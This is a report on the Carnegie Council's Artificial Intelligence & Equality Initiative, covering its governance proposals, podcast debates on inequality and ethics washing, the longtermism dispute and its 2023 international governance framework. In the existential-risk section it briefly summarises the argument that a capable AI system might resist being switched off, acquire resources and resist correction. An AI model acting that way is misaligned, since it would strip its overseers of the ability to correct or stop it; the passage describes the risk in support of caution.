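# The Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence &amp; Equality Initiative

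## What the initiative was and the proposals it grew from (to 2021)

The Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative (AIEI) was a programme of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit organisation in New York. Wendell Wallach, a scholar of ethics and technology, and Anja Kaspersen, a diplomat, co-directed it. The initiative studied how artificial intelligence (AI) widens or narrows inequality. It ran a podcast, published essays and, in 2023, proposed a framework for governing AI internationally. It has since closed. The Carnegie Council's page *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative* gives its years as 2019 to 2024 and lists its directors and advisers as former.

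The Carnegie Council is more than a century old. At a 2021 event, transcribed in the Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation*, its president, Joel Rosenthal, described it as nonpartisan and independent, with a mission to identify ethical issues, convene experts on them and bring the results to a wide audience. The Council is easily confused with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a separate body with its own Technology and International Affairs Program. The Endowment's publications on similar subjects include Kavanagh's *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges* (2019), on governing new technologies.

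Before he worked on AI ethics, Wallach took part in the civil rights and anti-war movements of the 1960s, acted as a spiritual mentor in the 1970s and ran two computer companies in the early years of personal computing, as Kaspersen recounts in the Carnegie Council's podcast *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021). He then turned to academic work and chaired the technology and ethics studies at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. With Colin Allen he wrote *Moral Machines* (2008), an early survey of machine ethics, the field that asks whether engineers can make a machine's choices sensitive to moral considerations. Wallach distinguishes "operational" morality, in which engineers fix the values in advance for a narrow setting, from "functional" morality, in which a system such as a self-driving car must assess a situation that its designers did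 not foresee. In *A Dangerous Master* (2015), he turned to society's adoption of technology and argued that people should keep it to a pace they can manage.

Kaspersen attended three expert workshops on AI that Wallach helped to lead from 2015 to 2018, each time while working for a different international organisation. At the first she represented the World Economic Forum, where she led work on geopolitics, security and new technologies. By the second she had moved to the Red Cross's international committee, where she ran strategic engagement and the work on new technologies, and by the third she was director of disarmament affairs at the United Nations in Geneva. Wallach gives these details in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the draft final report on the workshops. The Council now lists her under IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical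 standards.

The initiative declared five aims:

- to lay the foundation for an inclusive dialogue on the benefits, risks and trade-offs of AI
- to nurture a community of practice across disciplines and generations
- to establish a forum for people who must decide how to develop and deploy AI
- to hold open conversations and guided inquiries across disciplines
- to make ethics a usable tool for decisions about putting AI into daily life

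All five concern discussion and judgment. None commits the initiative to a policy or a measurable change in inequality, so its success is hard to assess on its own terms.

The Council lists 46 former members of the initiative's board of advisers, among them the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Lassina Zerbo, a former prime minister of Burkina Faso. Kaspersen and Wallach (2023) write in *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance*, a submission to the United Nations, that the board spanned more than 20 nations.

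That submission also dates the initiative's founding to 2020, a year later than the Council does. The Council's archive cannot confirm either date, because it lists talks from as early as 2016 under the initiative's name. When Rosenthal introduced Wallach at a webinar in May 2020, he mentioned the international congress Wallach was organising but not the initiative. In March 2021 he still called the initiative new. Both remarks fit 2020 a little better, though planning may well have begun the year before.

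It is unclear who funded the work. The Council's page lists no funder, and the public records consulted for this report don't identify who funded Wallach's Carnegie-Uehiro fellowship. The missing information matters somewhat more here than for most programmes because the initiative wrote about the power of wealthy technology companies.

### Why law arrives late

The initiative's thinking on governance grew out of Wallach's earlier work with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who later joined the board. They started from the pacing problem, the lag between the deployment of a technology and the laws and oversight that apply to it. In *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics*, Wallach and Marchant (2019) explained why regulating faster is not a simple fix. Under traditional regulation, lawmakers and agencies must follow slow procedures,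 some of which exist as safeguards. If they follow these procedures, no suitable rule is ready when a new application begins to affect people, but if they rush, the rule is likely to be obsolete by the time they enact it.

AI makes this worse because it cuts across industries and the jurisdictions of many agencies, and some of the concerns it raises, such as unemployment caused by automation, fall under no regulator. In an essay for the workshop report, Marchant concluded that governments would not regulate AI comprehensively "for some time" unless a disaster forced them to. The forecast held for a few years. But by September 2023, Kaspersen and Wallach were citing the European Union's AI Act as a comprehensive legal framework, so the pacing problem can delay such regulation without making it impossible.

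Even if legislatures worked quickly, they would face a second difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in a 1980 book. A technology is easiest to change early, when nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time people know the effects, the technology is often too entrenched to change. In the Carnegie Council's May 2020 webinar, *Agile Global Governance*, Wallach complained that many legislators treat the dilemma as a reason to think they can do nothing. He preferred to introduce many ideas for oversight early, accept that some will fail, and develop those that take hold. He thought there was still some time to do this for AI because society did not yet depend deeply on machines that make decisions by themselves.

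Such a strategy needs somebody to watch the technology as it develops and notice which measures are working. Existing agencies, each with its own remit, were poorly placed to do that, so Wallach and Marchant wanted a new kind of body.

### Governance coordinating committees

In *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Wallach and Marchant (2013) proposed a coordinating committee for each new technology and suggested trying the idea with robotics or synthetic biology. Marchant and Wallach (2015) developed the idea in detail in *Coordinating Technology Governance* and called the body a governance coordinating committee (GCC).

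Their main example of the need for a coordinator was nanotechnology in the United States. In the 2000s, federal agencies, universities, standards bodies, companies and advocacy groups worked on its risks at the same time. More than a dozen significant voluntary schemes appeared, and nobody reconciled them. The nearest thing to a coordinator, the International Council on Nanotechnology, got most of its money from industry members, which each paid $50,000 a year, so some advocacy groups were reluctant to join.

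Marchant and Wallach compared a GCC to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together. The committee would gather the existing and proposed rules for one technology in one place, look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions, and bring the parties together to address them. For drones, it might flag privacy and surveillance as matters that the Federal Aviation Administration would not cover, and work out with companies, legislatures and advocacy groups who should oversee them and who should pay. It would also run a clearinghouse of published research, without generating its own data, and help journalists and the public tell imminent harms from speculative ones. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) added early warning of problems that no programme covered and a system for scoring programmes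 against their stated goals.

The two authors were less exact about membership. They wanted a steering committee drawn from government, industry, advocacy groups, the sciences and social sciences, and the public, and they hoped a respected retired leader would make founding a GCC a personal mission. They contrasted this with the committees of the US National Research Council, in which 12 to 20 experts without a direct stake meet for a year or two, partly in private, and write a consensus report. A GCC would deal openly with the interested parties, possibly hundreds of organisations, and would not expect them to agree. Companies had to take part because they make many of the decisions about which products reach the market.

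The committee would look first to soft law, meaning standards, principles, codes of conduct and certification schemes that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. It would recommend hard law, such as binding statutes and treaties, only where everything else had proved impossible or insufficient. Marchant and Wallach favoured this order because organisations can adopt and revise a code much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, several codes can run side by side as experiments, and a code can apply across borders. The order would also give the committee some leverage. It could warn an industry that it would propose a more bureaucratic law to the legislature unless the industry governed itself credibly. The legislature would have reason to listen because the committee had already tried the alternatives.

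In his essay for Wallach's report, Marchant called soft law a "second best solution". He acknowledged that only responsible companies comply, that the wording is often too vague for anyone to check compliance, and that some firms use a code to appear to be solving a problem when they are not. He also noted that soft law reassures the public less than regulation does.

To make up for the lack of direct enforcement, Wallach and Marchant in 2018 collected indirect means:

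- The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and treats a company's breach of its own public commitment as deception.
- A court can use an industry standard to judge whether a defendant took reasonable care.
- Governments and large firms can refuse to buy from suppliers who do not meet a standard.
- Insurers can require a risk management programme before they provide cover, as some had begun to do for companies that handle nanomaterials.
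- Research funders and journals can impose similar conditions on scientists.

These mechanisms can be effective, and several had already worked in other fields, but their reach is uneven. The trade commission's theory of deception applies to a firm that breaks a promise but not to one that never made any, which could even discourage companies from signing a demanding code. Insurers care about harms that lead to claims, so they address vehicle crashes much better than a slow shift of income from workers to shareholders. This is a serious limit for a programme that would soon take equality as its subject.

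Marchant and Wallach raised the hardest objections to the committee themselves. They asked where it would get its authority, to whom it would answer, and who would choose its members. They thought funding was probably the most troublesome question. The money could come from legislation, a private foundation, or government and industry together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute. Industry money alone would create a real or perceived conflict of interest. They also saw that the plan was circular, because a GCC needs credibility to gain influence and influence to become credible. They conceded that some readers would find the whole idea "hopelessly naive". In response, they proposed starting with a pilot in a young field where positions had not yet hardened, and named AI and synthetic biology as candidates.

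No government took up the offer. In 2018 Wallach and Marchant acknowledged that no country had set up a GCC, but argued that this mattered less than the thinking the model had encouraged at the United Nations and in Davos. That standard is generous for an institutional proposal, because almost any idea that people discuss would meet it.

Other scholars wanted stronger bodies. Ryan Calo, a law professor, had proposed a federal robotics commission for the United States, and others called for an international AI organisation. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) placed the coordinating committees among the decentralised options and drew on the history of international institutions. It concluded that a well-designed central regime could help, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. This warning favours a light,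 adjustable body like the GCC, but it does not show that such a body could make powerful companies or states change course. The GCC's proponents never claimed that it would do more than advise and influence.

### The congress planned for Prague

Wallach and Marchant had designed the GCC for the United States. In the spring of 2016, Wallach and Kaspersen began a project, Building Global Infrastructure for the Governance of AI, that aimed to create an international committee with national and regional counterparts. Some issues, such as a treaty on autonomous weapons, can only be settled internationally. Many poorer countries also lack the means to write their own standards, and companies and researchers from a few rich regions dominated the discussion.

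The plan for a congress developed at the expert workshops that Kaspersen attended. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, ran them with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. At the last workshop, in the spring of 2018, Wallach suggested holding an International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (ICGAI) in 2020 or 2021. The participants thought this was too slow and unanimously asked for one within a year if possible. On 26 September 2018, during the UN General Assembly, about 70 representatives of companies and international organisations met in New York and endorsed holding the congress in November 2019.

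At that stage, Wallach and Marchant wanted the congress to draft preliminary guidelines for algorithms whose workings nobody can fully explain. The guidelines would cover when such systems may be exempt from transparency requirements, which tests they must pass before use, and where they should not be deployed at all. The congress was also meant to prepare the way for a permanent body.

Wallach led ICGAI with James Clark, founder of the World Technology Network, an organisation that gives awards for innovation. Michael Møller, a former head of the UN office in Geneva, chaired ICGAI. The Council joined as co-convener, and ICGAI also credits the City of Prague, IEEE, the accounting firm PwC and others with support. An anonymous foundation offered a matching grant to bring people from small nations, indigenous peoples and other underserved communities. At least twelve of ICGAI's listed advisers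 also sat on the initiative's board, as did Møller.

The organisers held preparatory workshops in Delhi, London and at Stanford University. They held another in Brussels in February 2020, mostly with officials of the European Commission and experts from member states. GoodAI, a Czech AI company, helped to organise the Brussels workshop. According to its *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020), participants wanted to combine the enforcement of hard law with the agility of soft law. They observed that self-regulation by industry often fails, and looked instead to outside standards bodies such as IEEE.

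By then the organisers had delayed the congress to 16 to 18 April 2020, at the National Museum in Prague. The City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress* announced up to 450 participants. Six weeks before the opening, the pandemic forced the organisers to call off the April meeting. They first postponed it to October, and in May Wallach told the Carnegie Council webinar that he expected another delay, to the following spring, but the Prague meeting never took place.

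Even without the pandemic, the congress would probably have achieved less than planned in 2018. While Wallach was organising it, the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7 and the G20 had all begun their own work on AI. Wallach said in May 2020 that the organisers could not determine who the delegates would be or ensure that they represented any population proportionally, so the meeting would not be a congress in the legislative sense. China had committed to attend, and the United States was still considering it. Wallach added that neither the leading nations nor the companies wanted an international mechanism with much enforcement power.

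### The online sessions and the Global Governance Network for AI

Two online sessions, on 24 March and 13 April 2021, replaced the congress. ICGAI's *Events* gives the theme of the first as cooperation between existing governance projects, and the theme of the second as "meaningful inclusivity", the question of who gets a say.

In a March talk that bore directly on the case for soft law, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy presented a comparison of 30 countries. Her team had found a significant gap between the AI principles and human rights conventions that governments had endorsed and their actual practice. Wallach also sounded less hopeful about principles than he had in his papers with Marchant. By some counts there were already more than 150 lists of them, and he warned that talk of AI ethics could turn into ethics washing, which gives a false impression that somebody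 is dealing with a product's ethical problems, while the digital economy continued to deepen inequality. He told the Carnegie Council audience that this concern had led him and Kaspersen to start the initiative.

He also presented ICGAI's main proposal, a Global Governance Network for AI. It came out of the Stanford workshop, where 20 to 25 people from governments, universities, Microsoft and Google had met. They assumed that many institutions would share the governance of AI, with no single authority in charge. They found no way for these institutions to cooperate, or for people affected by AI systems to influence which ones come into use. The network was meant to provide both. Wallach described related proposals for groups of stakeholders to elect representatives they trusted, so that those in power no longer chose who spoke for everyone else. ICGAI expected any new international mechanism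 to start without enforcement authority and to offer only "light coordination".

The network was thus a global GCC with more attention to representation. The older plan's problems of authority and money remained unsolved, and somebody would also have to decide which groups counted as stakeholders and how many seats each should have.

It also had a competitor with a much stronger claim to legitimacy. The UN Secretary-General had proposed an advisory body on global AI cooperation, with members from governments, companies and civil society. Wallach said that this body looked very similar to ICGAI's idea, and that the thinking behind the network had influenced the UN's. He could plausibly have had some influence, because he had contributed to the UN panel on digital cooperation that produced the proposal. The Stanford workshop could hardly have influenced the panel, which reported in 2019, because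 ICGAI dates its workshops to early 2020. Wallach left it to the April session to consider whether the UN body could be made strong enough, or whether the world would need something new beside it.

Nobody appears to have set up the network. ICGAI's account, written after the project ended in 2021, describes it only as a proposal. According to that account, the organisers turned to supporting the UN's plans and contributing to consultations on the advisory body. Wallach and Kaspersen used the network's central ideas (a coordinating body, starting with soft law, and monitoring gaps) in the framework that the initiative published in 2023.

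## What the podcast and essays argued about inequality and AI ethics (2020 to 2022)

The initiative's most regular output was its podcast, *Artificial Intelligence & Equality*. It grew out of two webinars in autumn 2020, in which James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute spoke about the future of work and Christina Colclough, a campaigner for workers' rights in the digital economy, about what workers needed. The first podcast, by the Carnegie Council's count, was an 11 December 2020 interview with Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the International Telecommunication Union about internet access.

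Kaspersen, Wallach or both usually interviewed a single guest at length. Many guests came from outside AI research. In February 2022 alone, the Carnegie Council released interviews with Jürgen Stock, the secretary general of Interpol; Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chipmaker NVIDIA; and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Other people occasionally hosted in 2024. The last episode that the Carnegie Council lists, with Sara Hooker of the research group Cohere for AI, dates from 31 July 2024. Episodes were still coming out often then, with ten in little more than four months.

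### Workers and the software that manages them

Colclough had led work on the future of jobs at UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. In her November 2020 webinar, transcribed in English in the Carnegie Council's *L'IA comme outil d'autonomisation des travailleurs, avec Christina J. Colclough* (2020), she said that more and more people were in insecure work with few rights, and asked how they could afford to retrain. Employers and unions agreed that people would need new skills, but employers never mentioned who would pay. An Uber driver cannot go two or three weeks without income to attend a course. Colclough wanted the law to require companies that invest in disruptive technology to invest in their workers' training and careers too.

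She also worried about software that selects, monitors and dismisses people. An algorithm might screen somebody out as unfit for a job and never show them the advertisement, and they could hardly contest a decision they did not know about. Before the pandemic, she had asked audiences of employers whether they had any procedure for governing such systems or knew how to examine them, and they all said no.

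Colclough proposed that workers help govern these systems. She also proposed that the International Labour Organization adopt a convention on workers' data rights, because data protection laws in places such as California, Thailand and Australia exempted workers. She was developing the idea of a log that would accompany each tool and record its training data, its instructions and an assessment of its effects. A German company that bought an American hiring tool could then check whether the tool suited German conditions, and the national data authority could inspect the log.

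Colclough and Wallach disagreed about soft law. She thought principles were almost worthless unless governments gave some authority the power to check compliance. Wallach defended soft law as a first step but shared her fear that companies would endorse principles and not act on them. When a listener asked for an accountability structure that worked, Colclough named collective agreements between workers and employers. These can bind an employer without a new statute, though Wallach and Marchant had not included them in their 2018 list of indirect means of enforcement. They offer much less where unions are weak, and Colclough pointed out that in some countries up to 98 percent of workers are in the informal economy.

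Later research supports Colclough's warning about automated management. On a University of Oxford podcast (2026), a researcher who had begun studying gig work about 15 years earlier said that technology had replaced gig work's managers rather than its workers, as companies automated everything from hiring to firing. Unions are still asking for the say Colclough wanted. In Brookings' *Molly Kinder and Christy Hoffman discuss how workers can shape the use* of generative AI, Hoffman, the head of UNI Global Union, argued in 2025 that technology succeeds far more often when employers introduce it with the people who will use it.

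### Ethics, power and moral machines

In January 2022 Wallach and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, discussed why existing ethics was inadequate for AI. Philosophers usually sort ethical theories into three families, which judge actions by rules and duties, by their consequences, or by the character people develop through habit. Vallor works in the third, virtue ethics, but thought all three had been too concerned with individuals. Technologies that affect the whole planet call for collective decisions, and she knew of no ethics that explained how people with very different values could make them.

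According to the Carnegie Council's transcript, Vallor also thought that ethics had inherited the biases of the privileged men who wrote most of it. Aristotle, for example, would have denied citizenship to people skilled in crafts because they provided services to others. She saw these biases as one reason philosophers had neglected care, service and maintenance until feminist thinkers took them up. She wanted designers to aim for those values instead of speed and scale.

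Some critics, including the scholar Kate Crawford, had concluded that people should talk about power instead of ethics. Vallor agreed that AI ethics lacked the concepts to deal with power, but argued that without ethics nobody can tell legitimate power from illegitimate. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks ethics is irrelevant, but it does less to address Wallach's worry, raised in the same conversation, that corporations had co-opted the language of ethics.

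Wallach described ethics as a way of making decisions under uncertainty, in which people choose a course, accept its drawbacks, and work to reduce the harms it causes. Vallor objected that a vicious person could be very good at weighing trade-offs. She also argued that focusing on reducing harm takes the present idea of a good society for granted, when people should be asking which future they want and who gets to choose it. By her argument, a company that removes the errors from a hiring tool still needs to ask whether anybody wanted the tool.

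Vallor doubted that AI research was heading towards machines that people could trust with moral decisions. In May 2022, Colin Allen, Wallach's co-author on *Moral Machines*, discussed one attempt, the Allen Institute for AI's Delphi (which Wallach mistakenly credited to OpenAI). The program gave moral verdicts on situations that users typed in. Its developers had trained a language model on selected texts and human judgments to label acts as wrong, acceptable or fine.

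Certain words easily skewed Delphi's verdicts. In Allen's account, published by the Carnegie Council, Delphi labeled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children wrong, but genocide acceptable if it saved a certain number of people. When Allen described a project that put automated moral verdicts on the internet, Delphi labeled that unacceptable. Within weeks, the developers added disclaimers that Delphi was only a research experiment.

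Allen blamed Delphi's failures on its design. *Moral Machines* had distinguished a bottom-up approach, in which a system learns from examples of human behaviour, from a top-down approach, in which engineers write explicit moral rules. The book recommended a hybrid, because examples reproduce people's prejudices and rules cannot cover every case. Delphi's developers rejected rules and relied on examples. The failures are good evidence against that choice, though Allen had no working hybrid to compare Delphi with.

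Allen also thought that people overlook how much they adapt to machines. A friend told him that a Google drawing game got better at recognising her sketches as she played, but the program was not learning. It showed her drawings that it had recognised, and she began to draw like them. He feared that people would come to rely on systems that had mostly worked so far, and suggested occasionally surprising users with cases that exposed the limits of their understanding.

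### The mapping essays

Kaspersen and Wallach set out their own view of the subject in *Mapping AI & Equality*, a series of five short essays from January and February 2022. The first, on the Carnegie Council's website, explains that they chose equality because they thought it a revealing way to assess the broader effects of AI on society. They added that machine learning was a poor match for the ways children learn, but that even limited forms of it could help or harm people.

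The second essay defines "AI" and "equality" very broadly. Some researchers reserve "AI" for abilities such as learning and planning, but the directors wrote that they did not always separate these abilities from simpler algorithms or from tasks that people perform, because the digital economy combines all three. Their idea of equality included economic equality, equal opportunity and fair treatment. They did not want equality in every respect, since people have different talents and societies generally tolerate some differences in wealth.

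To organize such a wide subject, the directors tried to distinguish the effects of an algorithm itself, the effects of the data it learns from or analyses, and the effects of people's decision to use a particular tool. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better data may help if a sentencing program repeats the racial bias in old court records, but more accurate software makes matters worse if a government uses face recognition to follow its critics. The later essays seldom apply the distinction. The directors applied it to unequal internet access and concluded that AI plays no significant role in that problem, although they had opened the podcast by discussing it.

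The third essay, the Carnegie Council's *Mapping AI & Equality, Part 3* (2022), is about human agency. The directors argued that personalised advertising and propaganda let a small group manipulate everyone else, and that talk of superior machines encourages people to hand over decisions. Manufacturers were already arguing that they should be exempt from some forms of liability because autonomous systems are safer. The directors wanted governments to ban or strictly regulate systems that might cause harm and that engineers cannot understand or control.

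They also listed abilities that engineers did not know how to build into AI, including common sense, understanding of meaning, moral intelligence and empathy. In his interview, Allen similarly called machines "fundamentally dumb" and noted that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, rambled, contradicted itself and could not edit its own work. He said a child could learn both chess and Go, while each game-playing system could play only one game.

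Most of this is out of date. By late 2026, general-purpose models can work on long software projects, correct their own mistakes and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. People still disagree about whether they have anything like empathy. Allen had seen such a misjudgment before. *Moral Machines* described the poor state of speech recognition, and only a few years later Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone.

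The argument about inequality mostly holds despite this error, because a biased program can harm people whether or not it is intelligent. But the directors also argued that the best decisions would always combine a computer's output with human oversight, partly because of what machines could not do. Today that argument has to rest more on the need for a person to be accountable for a decision.

The fourth essay, the Carnegie Council's *Mapping AI & Equality, Part 4* (2022), discusses both the harms and benefits of AI. The harms include biased sentencing tools and face recognition that produces many false matches, often for disadvantaged people. The directors wrote that California had therefore banned police from using any form of biometric surveillance. This overstates the law, which dealt with police body cameras, as the link they cited indicates.

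Their main example of a benefit is PULA, a company that insures small farmers in Africa. Drought destroys crops there about once a decade and can leave a farmer without money for the next planting. PULA arranged for seed and fertiliser companies to include an insurance policy with each purchase, and farmers register the policy by mobile phone. PULA applies deep learning to satellite data on cloud cover to find regions that had too little rain. Farmers in those regions automatically receive a certificate for new seed and fertiliser, so nobody has to visit each field to assess the damage.

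PULA claimed to have insured 5.1 million farmers and processed about 39 million claims. That would mean more than seven claims per farmer for a disaster that comes once in ten years, so the second figure may be a sum of money. The benefit also depends as much on mobile phones and on selling the policy with the seed as it does on AI. The directors said it was unclear whether such successes justified the harms of AI elsewhere.

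The last essay, the Carnegie Council's *Mapping AI & Equality, Part 5* (2022), describes a "distribution crisis". According to the essay, new technologies have usually created more jobs than they destroyed, but seldom for the people who lost the old ones, and productivity gains have gone increasingly to owners of capital. Governments have joined a "cult of innovation" and hesitated to regulate, so companies have kept the profits and left society to deal with the costs. The directors repeat Colclough's demand that companies pay for training.

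As evidence, they mentioned that investors in technology had prospered during the pandemic while hundreds of millions of people lost their jobs. This shows a widening gap but is little evidence about AI's role, because lockdowns caused many of those losses. The economist Daron Acemoglu supports the argument better. At an event reported by The Hamilton Project, he distinguished five kinds of technology and said that only the kind that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. He said AI could create new tasks but was not heading in that direction. This is an expert's judgment about where AI is heading, and it doesn't establish how much of the present inequality AI has caused.

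### Why ethics talk did not change practice

By late 2021 the directors were openly dissatisfied with their own field. That October, in the Carnegie Council's *Are You Actually Interested in the Ethics of AI?* (2021), Wallach warned that AI ethics could end up like business ethics. Business schools had hoped to make managers more ethical, but their students learned to argue convincingly that a business was ethical even if it was not. He contrasted companies that listen to critics with those that appoint a diverse advisory board that never asks difficult questions.

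A month later, Kaspersen and Wallach published their best-known essay of this period, the Carnegie Council's *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* (2021). They gave three reasons for the failure:

- **The debate was too narrow.** It concentrated on the development and deployment of AI systems, when many problems begin earlier, with the idea, the research and the design. It also left room for ethics washing, since companies could address the easier questions and avoid the fundamental ones.
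- **Talk had not changed practice.** Rules were unclear or missing, a few people made the decisions in private, and those who bought AI systems often did not understand them.
- **The discussion stayed among experts.** The public knew AI mostly from science fiction, and the people most at risk had the least say.

Kaspersen and Wallach called the companies' behaviour a "theater of ethics" in *We're failing at the ethics of AI*, their version for the World Economic Forum.

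Others thought the essay too mild. NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, quoted the technology writer Neil Raden, who said it had set off no alarm bells and was "more like a whimper". The complaint is fair about remedies, because the essay named no law, agency or deadline. Kaspersen and Wallach still wanted to repair ethics, but Munn (2022) went further in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, arguing that ethical principles were too vague to apply, cut off from an industry that ignored them, and without consequences for anyone who broke them.

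Their proposed solution implies that if more people take part in the debate and schools and governments invest in civic education, the public will understand what AI does to them. That understanding will then widen the debate and help turn principles into legally enforceable oversight. They said that education could help with the first two problems, but cited no case in which it had.

There is now some evidence for the first step. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people named possible harms of medical AI. Those who had seen no story mostly mentioned damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy, while those who discussed a story named a wider range, including cultural and political harms. The Shannon entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over more categories,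 was 2.33 without a story, 2.93 with a story alone and 3.70 with a story and discussion. The maximum for the study's 17 categories is about 4.1.

Participation is hard to do well. Wallach told Colclough that the same few people tended to speak for workers, women, indigenous communities and small nations. Allen warned that companies cannot put ten representatives in a room and expect a good result.

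The weakest step is the one from an informed public to binding rules. Colclough had already described how large technology companies spend millions to persuade politicians not to regulate, and education does not remove that advantage. Before the California law passed, the American Civil Liberties Union had shown that face recognition software mistook one in five of the state's legislators for criminals. This was a vivid demonstration to lawmakers by an organised group on a narrow question, which is quite different from years of general education.

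The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt (2026), in *Expert Comment*, observed that most people are now familiar with the term "ethics-washing". He added that criticism of AI can itself become an evasion if it hides people's responsibility for the values AI systems embody.

### Present harms and existential risk

The 2021 essay also argued that the AI ethics research that made headlines mostly concerned distant threats to humanity's survival, and that the public needed to hear more about harms already under way. Kaspersen and Wallach developed the point in the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (September 2022). They were responding to the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

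They accepted that guarding against threats to humanity deserves some money, perhaps more than now, and asked how much and at whose expense. They thought it would be absurd to spend a quarter of the world's resources on defence against asteroids, and that money spent on hypothetical pandemics cannot treat today's diseases. They also suspected that a billionaire with investments in AI might fund thinkers who worry about the remote future so that governments pay less attention to harms they could regulate now. They saw the same danger in *Our Common Agenda*, a programme in which the UN Secretary-General spoke of enhancing "long-termism".

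*Carnegie Council misunderstands longtermism*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, from which longtermism grew, objected that concern for the future does not require ignoring the present. Commenters disagreed. Some pointed out that MacAskill calls the future one priority among several. Others defended the directors, arguing that the UN can spend its money only once and noting that much international climate funding already comes out of aid budgets.

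People who work on catastrophic risk have a stronger reply, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Engineers find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do. A system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, so a sufficiently capable one might resist correction. If that is even modestly likely, waiting for proof means acting too late. Kaspersen and Wallach had weak grounds for dismissing this, because they used the Collingridge dilemma to argue that society should shape technologies before their effects are clear.

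Swoboda and colleagues also examined the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had caused both the talk and the boom. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the question because he works at the Future of Life Institute, but the argument does not depend on his position.

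The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risks. Headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about those risks without reducing concern about immediate harms.

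This counts heavily against the idea that the public can only worry about so much. But the directors' complaint in 2022 was mainly about funding and political attention, which a survey of readers cannot measure. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats that part of the question as open. Kaspersen and Wallach gave no figures for their claim that money for research on harmful present uses was hard or impossible to find. A grant from the Future of Life Institute had funded Wallach's own workshops on governing AI.

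Their description of existential risk as distant also relied partly on a low estimate of what AI could do. That estimate has proved too low, so the risk is now harder to leave for later. Some present harms may also add to the risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that political and social damage from existing systems could leave humanity less able to cope with other dangers.

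Wallach had softened his tone by May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. In the Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), he sorted concerns about AI into three groups: social justice and human rights, existential risk, and the use of AI to make decisions in cars, weapons and other systems. He sympathised with all three, though he called himself a "friendly skeptic" about the more futuristic worries. He asked AI's critics to stop attacking one another, because companies could more easily dismiss ethics when its defenders seemed divided. He did not say which measures they should support together.

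## The 2023 proposal for governing AI internationally, and what the UN has built since

Two months after Wallach's appeal for unity, the initiative proposed measures of its own. In June 2023 it held two expert workshops with the IEEE Standards Association. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, hosted one in Paris, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) hosted the other in Geneva. The Carnegie Council published *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) on 5 July.

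The Council named 24 participants, among them Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the ITU, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and Gary Marcus, but said that taking part did not imply endorsing the framework or any idea in it. The list therefore shows whom the initiative could bring together, without indicating how much support the plan had. The framework is also not the Council's official position. The Council described it as a proposal developed with IEEE, but a disclaimer attributes the views to the authors.

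### The five components

The drafters expected a new global body to take time, because governments disagree about how to govern technology. They therefore divided the work into five parts, some of which existing organisations could begin at once:

- A neutral technical organisation would keep track of which laws, standards and practices had won the widest acceptance around the world.
- A Global AI Observatory (GAIO) would collect and publish facts about AI systems, as close to real time as possible.
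- A normative body with limited enforcement powers would promote compliance with global standards. The drafters suggested that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office develop it together.
- A certification toolbox would help assessors check systems against the standards. Neither the companies that develop AI systems nor those that make the assessment tools could carry out the assessments.
- Technical tools, built into software or hardware, would help people audit AI systems. Everyone could use them free of charge. Companies would help to develop them but would have no final say over the norms, their enforcement or who received the tools.

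The proposal describes the observatory in the most detail. It would publish an annual report looking two to three years ahead and keep four registries: one of harmful incidents; one of new and expected applications; one of each system's history of tests and updates, along with the experience of countries that had used it; and one of where data, code and models came from. The OECD already had an AI observatory, but the drafters objected that it did not represent all countries, provided no oversight and did not analyse systems in enough depth.

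Suppose a company wants to sell a triage model, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, to hospitals in five countries. Under the proposal, it would first enter the model in the registry of new applications and record where the model's data and code came from. An independent assessor would test the model against medical software standards that the technical organisation had already identified as accepted by most countries, and then certify it. The certificate would go into the model's "technology passport", so that each country would not have to repeat the assessment.

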